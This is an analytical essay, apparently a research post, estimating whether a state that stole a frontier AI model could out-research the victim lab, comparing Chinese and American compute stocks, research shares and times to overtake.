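How much compute a state thief could give to research depends partly on whose model it steals. At the end of 2025, Nvidia chips, legal or smuggled, provided perhaps half of the compute in China. OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on Nvidia chips, so a thief that took the software along with the weights could start running them on those chips with little delay. ChinaTalk finds none of Google's or Amazon's own AI chips in China. Before running a stolen Gemini model, a thief would have to rewrite any software that Google had written only for its own hardware.

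The other half is mostly Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye. Each is equivalent to 0.76 H100s, so together they equal about 690,000 H100s.

Memory capacity should not be an obstacle. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's largest, takes up 1.6 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Thirteen of Huawei's 910C chips can hold that, and its CloudMatrix system connects 384 of them. The sizes of the leading American models are secret, but one would have to be about 30 times larger than DeepSeek's to fill a CloudMatrix.

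A chip has to read the model's active weights from memory again for each token it writes, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory, usually limits how fast a model writes, while arithmetic speed limits how fast it reads a prompt. Huawei has too little high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind that leading AI chips use. Epoch AI estimates that half of this year's Ascend chips, the 950PR model, therefore carry slower memory and are suited only to reading prompts. Their memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 3.2 for the 910C and 4 for the 950DT.

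Yet Huawei's output looks no worse when measured by memory bandwidth. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce 750,000 of the 950PR, 430,000 of the 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT in 2026. Their combined bandwidth equals that of about 1.15 million H100s, at 3.35 terabytes a second each, while their combined arithmetic speed equals that of 880,000. Ascend chips may therefore be somewhat better for running copies of an automated researcher than their rating in H100-equivalents suggests.

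Experiments and training are harder, because the chips have to work together and the software has to keep them all busy. Nvidia links 72 chips so that each can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them, and plans systems of 8,192. At that size it can't give every pair of chips a fast connection, so programmers must keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch thinks such systems could narrow the gap in practice but finds too little evidence from real use to say by how much.

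Huawei's chip software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a training run on them and went back to Nvidia chips.

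More recent attempts have gone better. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports the Shenzhen government's statement that 1,000 910C chips were enough to adjust all of that model's parameters in the later stage of training. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. If both accounts are right, Chinese developers can now do every stage of the work on domestic chips, though perhaps slowly.

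No source gives a figure for the loss. If an Ascend chip does two thirds of the research its rating implies, and half the stock is in Ascend chips, the thief's usable compute would be five sixths of the total on paper, or 1.6 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.9 million. The loss should shrink over time, because a stolen automated researcher could adapt software to the new chips itself. In the first months, though, that work would use some of the compute meant for research.

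### One company, several companies or the whole country

The thief's compute depends mostly on how many owners' chips it can use. Epoch AI has not yet broken down China's compute by company, so the totals for the first two settings are rough.

If the state hands the stolen model to one company, the most likely choice is a large internet company or a specialist developer. By Dean's figures, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu owned an average of about 190,000 H100-equivalents each at the end of 2024, and 300,000 is a fair guess for a year later. A large internet company also needs compute for its recommendation systems. Epoch estimates that Meta, the closest American counterpart, had a little over half of its compute in its frontier AI division, and some of that served users. A Chinese company that gave less compute to its AI customers and its other business could perhaps devote half of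 its compute to research.

A specialist such as DeepSeek could give research a much larger share of its compute, 80% or 90%, but it has far less compute to divide. Fifty thousand accelerators with the 910C's performance are equivalent to 38,000 H100s. DeepSeek's supply could grow, though. Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek is planning a one-gigawatt cluster. At the Horinger site's power use per chip, a gigawatt would run about 500,000 chips, equivalent to some 250,000 H100s. That is well above the 320,000 950DT chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in all of 2026.

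If several companies pooled their chips, the four internet companies would contribute about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and the specialists would add a little. Pooling would raise the research share somewhat, because the group could serve everyone's customers with one model running on its weakest chips. The companies would still need chips for their recommendation systems, so 55% is a reasonable estimate of the research share.

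For the whole country, one can start from everything and subtract what would have to continue:

| Use of the compute in China | Share |
|---|---|
| AI customers, cut from about a sixth | 10% |
| Recommendation systems and other existing business | 10% |
| Military, intelligence, surveillance and other science | 5% |
| Idle, faulty, hidden or badly connected chips | 10% |
| Left for AI research | 65% |

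Only the first and fourth rows are based on any evidence, and the fourth comes only from the 7% of chips that sit idle in Dean and Larsen's invented example, raised a little because the fleet has so many owners. The second row would be a severe cut for the internet companies. If they kept twice as much and the state's own uses also doubled, research would get 50%. If the state shut down almost everything else, research might get 80%.

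The three settings then look like this, in H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The last column applies the five-sixths discount for software to all of them:

| Setting | Total | Research share | Research compute on paper | Research compute after discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large company | 0.3 million | 50% (30–70%) | 0.15 million | 0.13 million |
| Several companies | 1.2 million | 55% (40–70%) | 0.66 million | 0.55 million |
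| Whole country | 1.9 million | 65% (50–80%) | 1.24 million | 1.03 million |

So "nearly all" is too high for any of the three. It would be true of a closed project to which the state had assigned a fixed set of chips and no customers. Such a project could give 90% or more of its compute to research, because it would lose only idle time and failures. But that share would apply only to the project's own chips. A project with 1.37 million H100-equivalents and a 90% share does about as much research as a country with 1.9 million and a 65% share. Applying the project's share to the country's total would overstate research compute. Ninety percent of ChinaTalk's 2.7 million would be 2.4 million, about twice what the whole-country setting supports.

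Two changes could raise the whole-country figure. Chinese companies could serve their AI customers from the chips they rent abroad, for as long as the American government allowed it. The rented 0.8 million would be enough for all of those customers, and the research share at home would rise to 75%. The state could also admit chips that it has so far kept out. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing has not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 and more memory, so these chips would add 600,000 H100-equivalents, and they already run Nvidia's software. With the stock of around 3 million H100-equivalents expected at the end of 2026, a 65% share gives a little under 2 million for research. With the Hong Kong chips and a 75% share, it would be 2.7 million.

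## Does the difference in shares outweigh the difference in total compute?

A state could put about 90% of a closed project's chips into research, but only about 65% of a whole country's. The table compares both figures with three of the research shares found for 2024 and 2025. The break-even columns are percentages of the victim's total compute.

| Victim's research share | Gap, thief at 90% | Break-even | Gap, thief at 65% | Break-even |
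|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% (OpenAI, 2024) | 1.3 | 79% | 0.9 | 109% |
| 60% (Anthropic, 2025) | 1.5 | 67% | 1.1 | 92% |
| 50% (OpenAI, 2025) | 1.8 | 56% | 1.3 | 77% |

Even a thief that gives research 90% of its compute, then, needs at least 55% to 80% of the victim's total compute. If it gives research only 65%, most of the advantage is gone. That thief would need more total compute than OpenAI had in 2024, because OpenAI gave research a larger share.

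The calculations below use national totals and the 65% share. A closed project's smaller total and 90% share would give much the same result.

### What the American developers have

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates the totals by drawing the uncertain inputs at random many times. The central figure is the median of the results, and the range leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents, with a research share added for each developer:

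| Developer | Total | 90% range | Research share | Research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 50% | 0.87 (0.6–1.3) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 60% | 0.95 (0.5–1.7) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 60% | 0.71 (0.5–1.1) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 60% | 0.60 (0.3–1.1) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 60% | 0.37 (0.3–0.5) |
| All five | 6.13 | | 57% | 3.5 (2.8–4.5) |

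The shares for OpenAI and Anthropic come from financial evidence, but the 60% for the other three is an assumption. The ranges in the last column allow for a research share of 40% to 65% at OpenAI, 50% to 70% at Anthropic and 40% to 80% elsewhere, with errors in the total and the share treated as independent. Epoch AI's documentation also gives a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000, but the difference is too small to matter here.

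The five developers had 6.1 million of a world stock of roughly 20 million. That stock includes chips that had been sold but were still in boxes or half-built data centres at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the working stock at about 16 million if chips take one quarter to install and 12 million if they take two. On these estimates, the five had between 38% and 51% of the world's working AI compute.

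China has about 10% of the world's compute, or roughly 2 million of 20 million H100-equivalents. That is more than the central estimate for any one American developer, though OpenAI and DeepMind could each have had more than 2 million. Errors in the world total hardly affect this comparison. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), a correction in April 2026 removed about 1 million H100-equivalents from the world total, which lowers China's 10% by only 100,000.

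ChinaTalk counts the chips directly and finds about 460,000 H100-equivalents that China bought legally, 450,000 that smugglers brought in and 900,000 that Chinese companies made. The total, 1.8 million, is close to the 1.9 million implied by Epoch AI's work on smuggling.

The Chinese total may still be slightly too high, because it covers every chip that has arrived, while OpenAI's figure covers only data centres already in operation. If 31% of China's chips were awaiting installation, as at Google, only 1.3 million would have been working. That estimate is probably too low, because Chinese companies bought their H20s, the weakened Nvidia chips made for their market, before a ban in April 2025 and had months to install them. The 65% research share also allows for some chips that are out of use.

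Totals from different dates can't be compared. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. By the end of 2026, OpenAI will probably have more than twice as much compute as China, which is expected to have 3 million. Comparing that 3 million with OpenAI's 1.74 million from a year earlier would instead give China 1.7 times OpenAI's compute.

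### Three thieves against one developer and against five

The next table compares a Chinese thief, under each of the three settings, with OpenAI, the developer with the largest central estimate, and with all five American developers combined. All figures are for the end of 2025 and include the one-sixth discount for running the stolen model partly on Chinese chips. A ratio of 1 means the thief and victim have equal research compute.

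| Thief | Research compute (millions) | Ratio to OpenAI's | Ratio to all five's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large company | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 0.14 (0.06–0.35) | 0.04 (0.02–0.08) |
| Several companies | 0.55 (0.34–0.90) | 0.63 (0.34–1.2) | 0.16 (0.09–0.27) |
| Whole country | 1.03 (0.70–1.5) | 1.18 (0.7–2.0) | 0.29 (0.19–0.46) |

Nobody has published a range for what individual Chinese companies own, so the first row allows the company's total to be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, and the second allows a factor of 1.5. The third uses Epoch AI's range of 1.5 million to 2.8 million. The ranges don't include the uncertainty about the software discount.

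A single Chinese company would have about a seventh of OpenAI's research compute, and no reasonable adjustment closes that gap. Several companies together would probably still have less than OpenAI, with roughly a 10% chance of having more. China as a whole is estimated to have 18% more than OpenAI. Given the ranges of the estimates, the chance that it would have more is about 70%, but that figure is rough because the ranges for the two research shares rest partly on judgement.

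The comparison also depends on which developer the thief steals from. The same whole-country thief would have had 1.1 times DeepMind's research compute, 1.4 times Anthropic's, 1.7 times Meta's and 2.8 times SpaceXAI's.

The thief would have had less than a third of the research compute of the five American developers combined, and less than half even at the top of the range. Even if China had 2.8 million H100-equivalents, put 80% of them into research and lost nothing to bad software, it would have 2.2 million for research, which is still less than the 2.8 million at the bottom of the Americans' range.

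How much this second comparison matters depends on whether the victim's rivals join forces with it. If they don't, a thief with more research compute than OpenAI might overtake OpenAI even though the five together have three times as much.

### Pooling matters more than the allocation gap

Pooling a country's chips and favouring research are separate decisions, and their effects can be calculated separately.

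If the Chinese state pooled all the compute in the country but gave research only half of it, as OpenAI did, there would be no allocation gap. The thief would have 0.79 million H100-equivalents for research after the software discount, or 91% of what OpenAI had. If the state instead left the stolen model with one large company, and that company put all its chips into research, the thief would have 0.25 million, or 29% of OpenAI's research compute.

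Pooling the whole country's compute, instead of using one company's, multiplies the thief's total by more than six. Raising the research share from OpenAI's 50% to the theoretical maximum of 100% would only double research compute. So whether the thief comes close to its victim depends mainly on pooling. With the whole country's chips pooled, the two sides have nearly equal totals, and the thief's research share, 1.3 times the victim's, is enough to turn a small deficit in total compute into a small lead in research compute.

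The argument about theft was meant for a thief with less total compute than its victim, but on paper China's 1.9 million was 9% more than OpenAI had. China has less usable compute than OpenAI only because of the discount for Chinese chips. The totals are close mainly because the comparison is between a whole country and one company.

Pooling would also be a large undertaking. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses "China" for companies based there, not for chips owned by the government. The state would have to take the chips, or direct their use, at a great many sites. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Matching OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would take 21 sites of that size.

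The thief's lead over OpenAI also depends on smuggled chips. With only the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that China bought legally or made, the thief would have 77% of OpenAI's research compute. Epoch AI counts almost 300,000 more H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists have alleged went missing or were diverted to China. Adding those brings the thief to 96%, so it moves ahead only if it also has chips that nobody has publicly traced. Epoch AI has good reason to think that many such chips exist, since most smuggling probably goes undetected, but its median estimate assumes that investigators have found only about a quarter of the smuggled chips.

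Renting chips abroad would instead raise the thief's research compute. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese users had access to about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, and ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays a similar figure for 2026 from the South China Morning Post. If the rented chips took over serving China's AI customers, the share of domestic compute used for research would rise to 75%, and the thief would have 1.4 times OpenAI's research compute. If the thief instead accepted the risk of discovery and used 90% of the rented chips directly for research, it would have about 2.2 times OpenAI's research compute, but only 55% of the five American developers' total.

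The United States could pool chips as well. Google, which owns DeepMind, had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's documentation, or 1.8 times China's total. Google rents many of them to other companies, so it could not simply hand them to DeepMind, but the Chinese state would face the same difficulty with chips that already have users. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. China's stock was 13% as large as theirs. A state thief can catch up by pooling chips only while its victim's country leaves its own divided among competing firms.

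### How sensitive the result is to each share

For the whole-country thief and OpenAI at the end of 2025, the ratio of research compute varies with the two research shares as follows:

| | OpenAI at 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief at 50% | 1.14 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Thief at 65% | 1.48 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Thief at 80% | 1.82 | 1.45 | 1.21 | 1.04 | 0.91 |
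| Thief at 90% | 2.04 | 1.64 | 1.36 | 1.17 | 1.02 |

The thief at 65% loses its lead once OpenAI's research share passes 59%. That falls within the 40% to 65% range for OpenAI's actual share in 2025, so the thief may never have had a lead. If the share was 50%, OpenAI could have erased the lead by ending about half of its free service. Ending all of it would have raised the research share to 68% and left the thief with 87% of OpenAI's research compute.

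At 80%, OpenAI would have had 1.39 million H100-equivalents for research, and the thief would have had three quarters of that. To match OpenAI again, the thief would need either a total of 2.6 million, which is near the top of Epoch AI's range for China, or a research share of 88%, which is more than a country could plausibly reach even if it shut down almost everything else.

Whether the thief could overtake OpenAI depends just as much on the thief's own research share. If the internet companies kept more of their chips and research got only half of China's compute, the thief would be behind whenever OpenAI's research share was above 45%. The evidence for the Chinese share is also much weaker than the evidence for OpenAI's, so better information about Chinese data centres would do more to firm up the answer than another year of OpenAI's accounts.

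### A thief with a quarter or a tenth of the victim's compute

A thief whose total is much smaller can still draw level if customers take up enough of the victim's chips. The victim's research share would have to fall to

thief's total ÷ victim's total × thief's research share

A thief with a quarter of the victim's compute would have research compute equal to 22.5% of the victim's total compute if it put 90% of its own compute into research, and 16% if it put in 65%. For a thief with a tenth of the victim's compute, the figures are 9% and 6.5%. The software discount lowers each figure by another sixth.

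No research share on record for 2024 or 2025 is near these figures. The lowest annual share with good evidence is OpenAI's, at about half. Anthropic's share in the third quarter of 2026 would have been low enough for a thief with a quarter of its compute only if its gross margin was near 50%, and the margin was probably higher. A thief with a tenth of the victim's compute would need the victim's research share to be as low as 9%, which Erdil's argument about balancing training and inference makes very unlikely.

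A single large Chinese company was in roughly this position at the end of 2025, with 17% of OpenAI's total compute. It would have matched OpenAI's research compute only if OpenAI had put 7% of its chips into research. China as a whole had 31% of the five American developers' total compute, and would have matched their research compute only if their average research share had been 17%.

Newer figures for the whole country show a change in the same direction. The American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter, slightly more than all the compute in China at the start of the year. SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents available in mid-2026, excluding what Anthropic rents.

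No estimates with ranges exist yet for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter cites outside forecasts that each will have 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centres by then, and says this would give them about four times as much computing power as a year before. For OpenAI that would be around 7 million H100-equivalents, and China's expected 3 million would be 43% of that. If OpenAI still gives half its compute to research, it would have 3.5 million for research, compared with the thief's 1.6 million. OpenAI's research share would have to fall to 23% for the thief to match it. Even the most favourable estimate of China's research compute, 2.7 million, is below OpenAI's 3.5 million.

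Anthropic might be easier to match. Five to six gigawatts would give it 4 to 5 million H100-equivalents if its chips were no more efficient than in 2025, and more if they were more efficient. If Anthropic had 4.7 million and used 35% of them for research, the whole-country thief would match its research compute. That share is close to the 32% that a 60% gross margin implies for the third quarter. The thief would then do as much research as Anthropic with about two thirds of its total compute, because the rest of Anthropic's chips would be serving customers. At an 80% margin, Anthropic's research share would be 66%, and the thief would have about half of Anthropic's research compute.

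## Would more research compute make the thief faster, and how long would overtaking take?

A thief with more research compute than its victim still starts behind, because the victim has kept working since it finished the stolen model. To overtake, the thief has to do research faster than the victim for long enough to make up the months it is behind. How much faster it can go depends on how much the extra chips speed up research.

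### What research compute buys

Research compute is used for experiments, training data, final training runs and copies of a model that work as researchers. The final runs, which produce the models a developer releases, use only a small part of it, about 10% at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. To get these shares, Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations each released model needed, how fast chips do such work and the price of renting them. They then compared that cost with research spending from about three months earlier, because developers pay for most of a model's research months before its release.

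MiniMax's figure is the least certain. About 40% of its final-run compute went to one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models would lower MiniMax's share to about 12%. That is a lower bound, because the total would still include the research behind those models.

Denain and Wu tentatively suggest that a follower may be able to spend more of its compute on final runs than a leader. A company at the frontier has to test many ideas to find the few that work, while a company further back can see what worked for others and skip much of the testing. MiniMax fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, since the share of compute it spends on final runs is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to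 draw a firm conclusion.

If they are right, a thief would need fewer experiments only while it was catching up. After that, it would have nobody to learn from and would have to run its own failed experiments, unless its spies kept delivering the victim's results.

A thief could probably run many copies of the automated researcher. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. A thief that had 5% of that memory and used a twentieth of its share for research agents could run between 80,000 and 430,000 of them, far more than any developer's research staff. As in Dean's forecast, the limit would be the chips left for their experiments.

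### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

If good thinking can replace experiments, a thief short of chips could have its agents choose their experiments more carefully. Otherwise, extra agents would mostly wait for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which is true. They modelled the speed at which a developer improves its algorithms as

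speed = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of its present algorithms, K its compute for experiments, L its research labour and θ a constant. The exponent φ allows ideas to become easier or harder to find as algorithms improve. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel. F combines compute and labour, and a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, abundant labour can make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, scarce compute limits progress however much labour there is.

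Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose over that period while computing got cheaper, so the researchers could check how far developers had moved from staff towards chips. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and compute easy to substitute for each other.

They then tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a developer can run near the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing got cheaper. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

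Neither estimate is very reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from OpenAI's 2024 spending. Using the wrong ratio would not distort their estimates if the true ratio was constant, but changes in it over the years would, and they warn that the second estimate could then be badly wrong. The second estimate also controls for training compute, which is the same series multiplied by three, so it depends only on changes in staff numbers.

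If the thief has a true automated researcher, σ matters less than the dispute suggests, because the thief's research labour also runs on chips. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, doubling both labour and compute doubles F, whatever σ is. A thief with twice its victim's research compute could run twice as many experiments and twice as many agents, and would improve its algorithms 2^λ times as fast from the same starting point. Whitfill and Wu's regressions don't estimate λ.

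Other forecasters simply choose the exponents. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

speed = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With labour held fixed, 1.5 times the compute gives 1.20 times the speed. If the number of agents rises in proportion to compute and they count fully as labour, the exponents add up to 1, and speed rises 1.5-fold. The formula also implies that making researchers more productive speeds up progress less than proportionally if research compute stays the same. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt doubts one reading of Anthropic's statements, that AI helps its staff as much as working four times as fast would. By the formula, even that gain would make progress only 2.1 times as fast.

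The best recent evidence about a real developer comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

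Tadepalli disputes the 80%, arguing that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more compute for experiments at the same time. Counting that compute separately brings AI's share below half. If Tadepalli is right, the side with more research compute has an advantage. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found informative before publication. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this included the analysis of bottlenecks.

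Theoretical work hasn't settled it either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) names experimental compute as a possible bottleneck but leaves it out of its model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues include it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), but they list how research spending is split among staff, data, experiments and inference as one of the biggest unknowns that developers could clear up.

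Some inventions yield large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, gives an invented example. A design that uses only part of a model at a time might save 10% in a small run and quadruple the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. Davidson concludes that this effect would probably do little to stop AI from rapidly improving itself on a fixed stock of chips. Between two rivals, though, it helps the one that can train the larger model. A thief whose chips are scattered across many sites could have more research compute than its victim and still gain less from some of its discoveries.

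### How big does a training run have to be?

Large training runs may be less of an obstacle than outsiders believed. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records, and credited rapid progress in algorithms. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published on December 4, gave the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI, which had released its own record two weeks earlier.

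A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 112 million H100-hours if the chips ran at a quarter of their peak speed, the middle of the range Denain and Wu assume for pre-training. That would cost $225 million at $2 an hour, or 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, could finish such a run in about two months if the software worked well. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently and would add to the time.

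The largest models may need more compute. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one user worries that actors with little compute may soon be able to train dangerous models without being monitored. Vladimir Nesov replies that the disclosure covers "most" of the year's Claude models, so the strongest could have exceeded 10^26 operations.

Research compute matters even when the final training run needs relatively little compute. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, and that compute remains an important basis of AI research and development (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Developers find better algorithms mostly by running experiments. A thief with enough compute for the final run would still need the recipe, which Anthropic used a great deal of compute to develop.

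Kaplan's data also show a way to improve a stolen model with less compute than training a successor from scratch. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, so the gains came from later stages of training. A thief could likewise train the stolen model further with reinforcement learning.

### What the stolen file lacks

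In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers three ways companies with little compute can keep up without theft: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. It judges the last the most useful and guesses that it reduces the disadvantage severalfold, but not enough to make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Olmo 3, whose developers used such outputs, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Theft helps more because the thief gets the whole model rather than an imitation. But Epoch AI notes that only inventing better methods gives a company a chance of overtaking, and it doubts that companies with less compute are any better at this, since the leaders can run more experiments and pay more for talent.

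The file would also be out of date. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, the best Claude on sale. A thief who copied Fable 5.2 in November would have had a model that Anthropic had already surpassed.

By some measures, such a theft would gain little. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to the June 1 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. A thief that stole a model and still ended up three months behind would have gained only a month over using an open-weight model. This understates the gain, because the four-month gap is measured against released models, and unreleased ones are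 further ahead. Open-weight models also trail by more in some fields, such as cyber capabilities, where the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI.

Training data is missing from the file too, and it may matter more than the design of the model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used a ten-millionth of 10^26 operations, so the proportions may differ at the frontier. A thief could have the stolen model write new training text, but would still lack the victim's data and the tasks the victim uses for reinforcement learning.

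Research speed also depends on code and on what the staff know. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes that its methods would help rivals who don't have them. The thief may have stolen many of those methods along with the weights, as Banerjee expects. Otherwise it would have to rediscover them, which can be quick. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, and several companies that followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months. Epoch adds that even a company that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it.

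### How long overtaking would take

Suppose the thief starts with a model as good as the one its victim had three months earlier. If its research goes faster than the victim's, then

months to overtake = lag ÷ (speed ratio − 1)

and the speed ratio is the ratio of the two sides' research compute raised to some exponent. The three months and the exponent are both assumptions. With an exponent of 0.5, speed rises with the square root of compute, which is close to Greenblatt's 0.45. A thief with 1.5 times its victim's research compute then works 1.22 times as fast and gains a little over a fifth of a month every month. It draws level after about 13 months.

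The next table repeats the calculation with weaker and stronger returns. The 1.18 column is the central estimate for a thief using all the compute in China against OpenAI at the end of 2025, and the last column is the top of that estimate's range. The calculation assumes that neither side's compute grows.

| Exponent | 1.18 times the victim's research compute | 1.5 times | 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
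| 0.3 | 59 months | 23 months | 13 months |
| 0.5 | 35 months | 13 months | 7 months |
| 0.75 | 23 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 1 | 17 months | 6 months | 3 months |

The exponent affects how long overtaking takes, but not which side is faster. A thief with less research compute than its victim falls further behind at every exponent in the table. The time to overtake is also proportional to the lag, so a thief that took an unreleased model one month old could overtake in a third of the time.

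Small differences in skill matter as much as these differences in compute. By Greenblatt's formula, a thief with 1.5 times the victim's compute loses its advantage if its research labour is 72% as effective as the victim's. At 80%, the thief still overtakes, but it takes about four years. The calculation therefore depends heavily on the stolen model being good enough to replace people, because the victim's staff already know their own methods and the thief's staff would have to learn them.

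Progress that speeds up as models improve would not by itself let the thief overtake sooner. If each side's pace depends on its own model and its own compute, the thief goes through the same stages as the victim, 1.22 times as fast, starting from a point the victim passed three months earlier. It therefore catches up after 13 months whether progress is steady or accelerating, though the victim gets further in that time if progress accelerates.

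Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration METR found compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. The victim would then reach superintelligence before the thief had caught up. But if the victim took exactly a year, a thief with 1.5 times the research compute would reach it only about a week later, and one with 1.18 times about two months later. A one-week lead would matter only if the victim could do something decisive with it.

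Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is not yet speeding itself up that much. In their model, acceleration sustains itself without more compute or staff only if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the current effect at around 9%, though they call the estimate rough and say the effect has been rising.

### When the victim's compute keeps growing

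So far both sides have kept the compute they started with. In reality the victim's revenue keeps buying it more. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the growth of compute spending in November 2026 at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If research compute grows as fast as spending and the thief's stays fixed, a 1.5-fold advantage disappears after

12 × log 1.5 ÷ log 4 = 3.5 months

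against Anthropic, and after 4.4 months against OpenAI. With square-root returns, the thief would by then have recovered 12 to 16 days of its three-month lag. After that it would lose ground. Stronger returns hardly help, because the victim's new chips become more valuable too. Even if speed rose in proportion to compute, the thief would make up less than a month against Anthropic before it began to fall behind.

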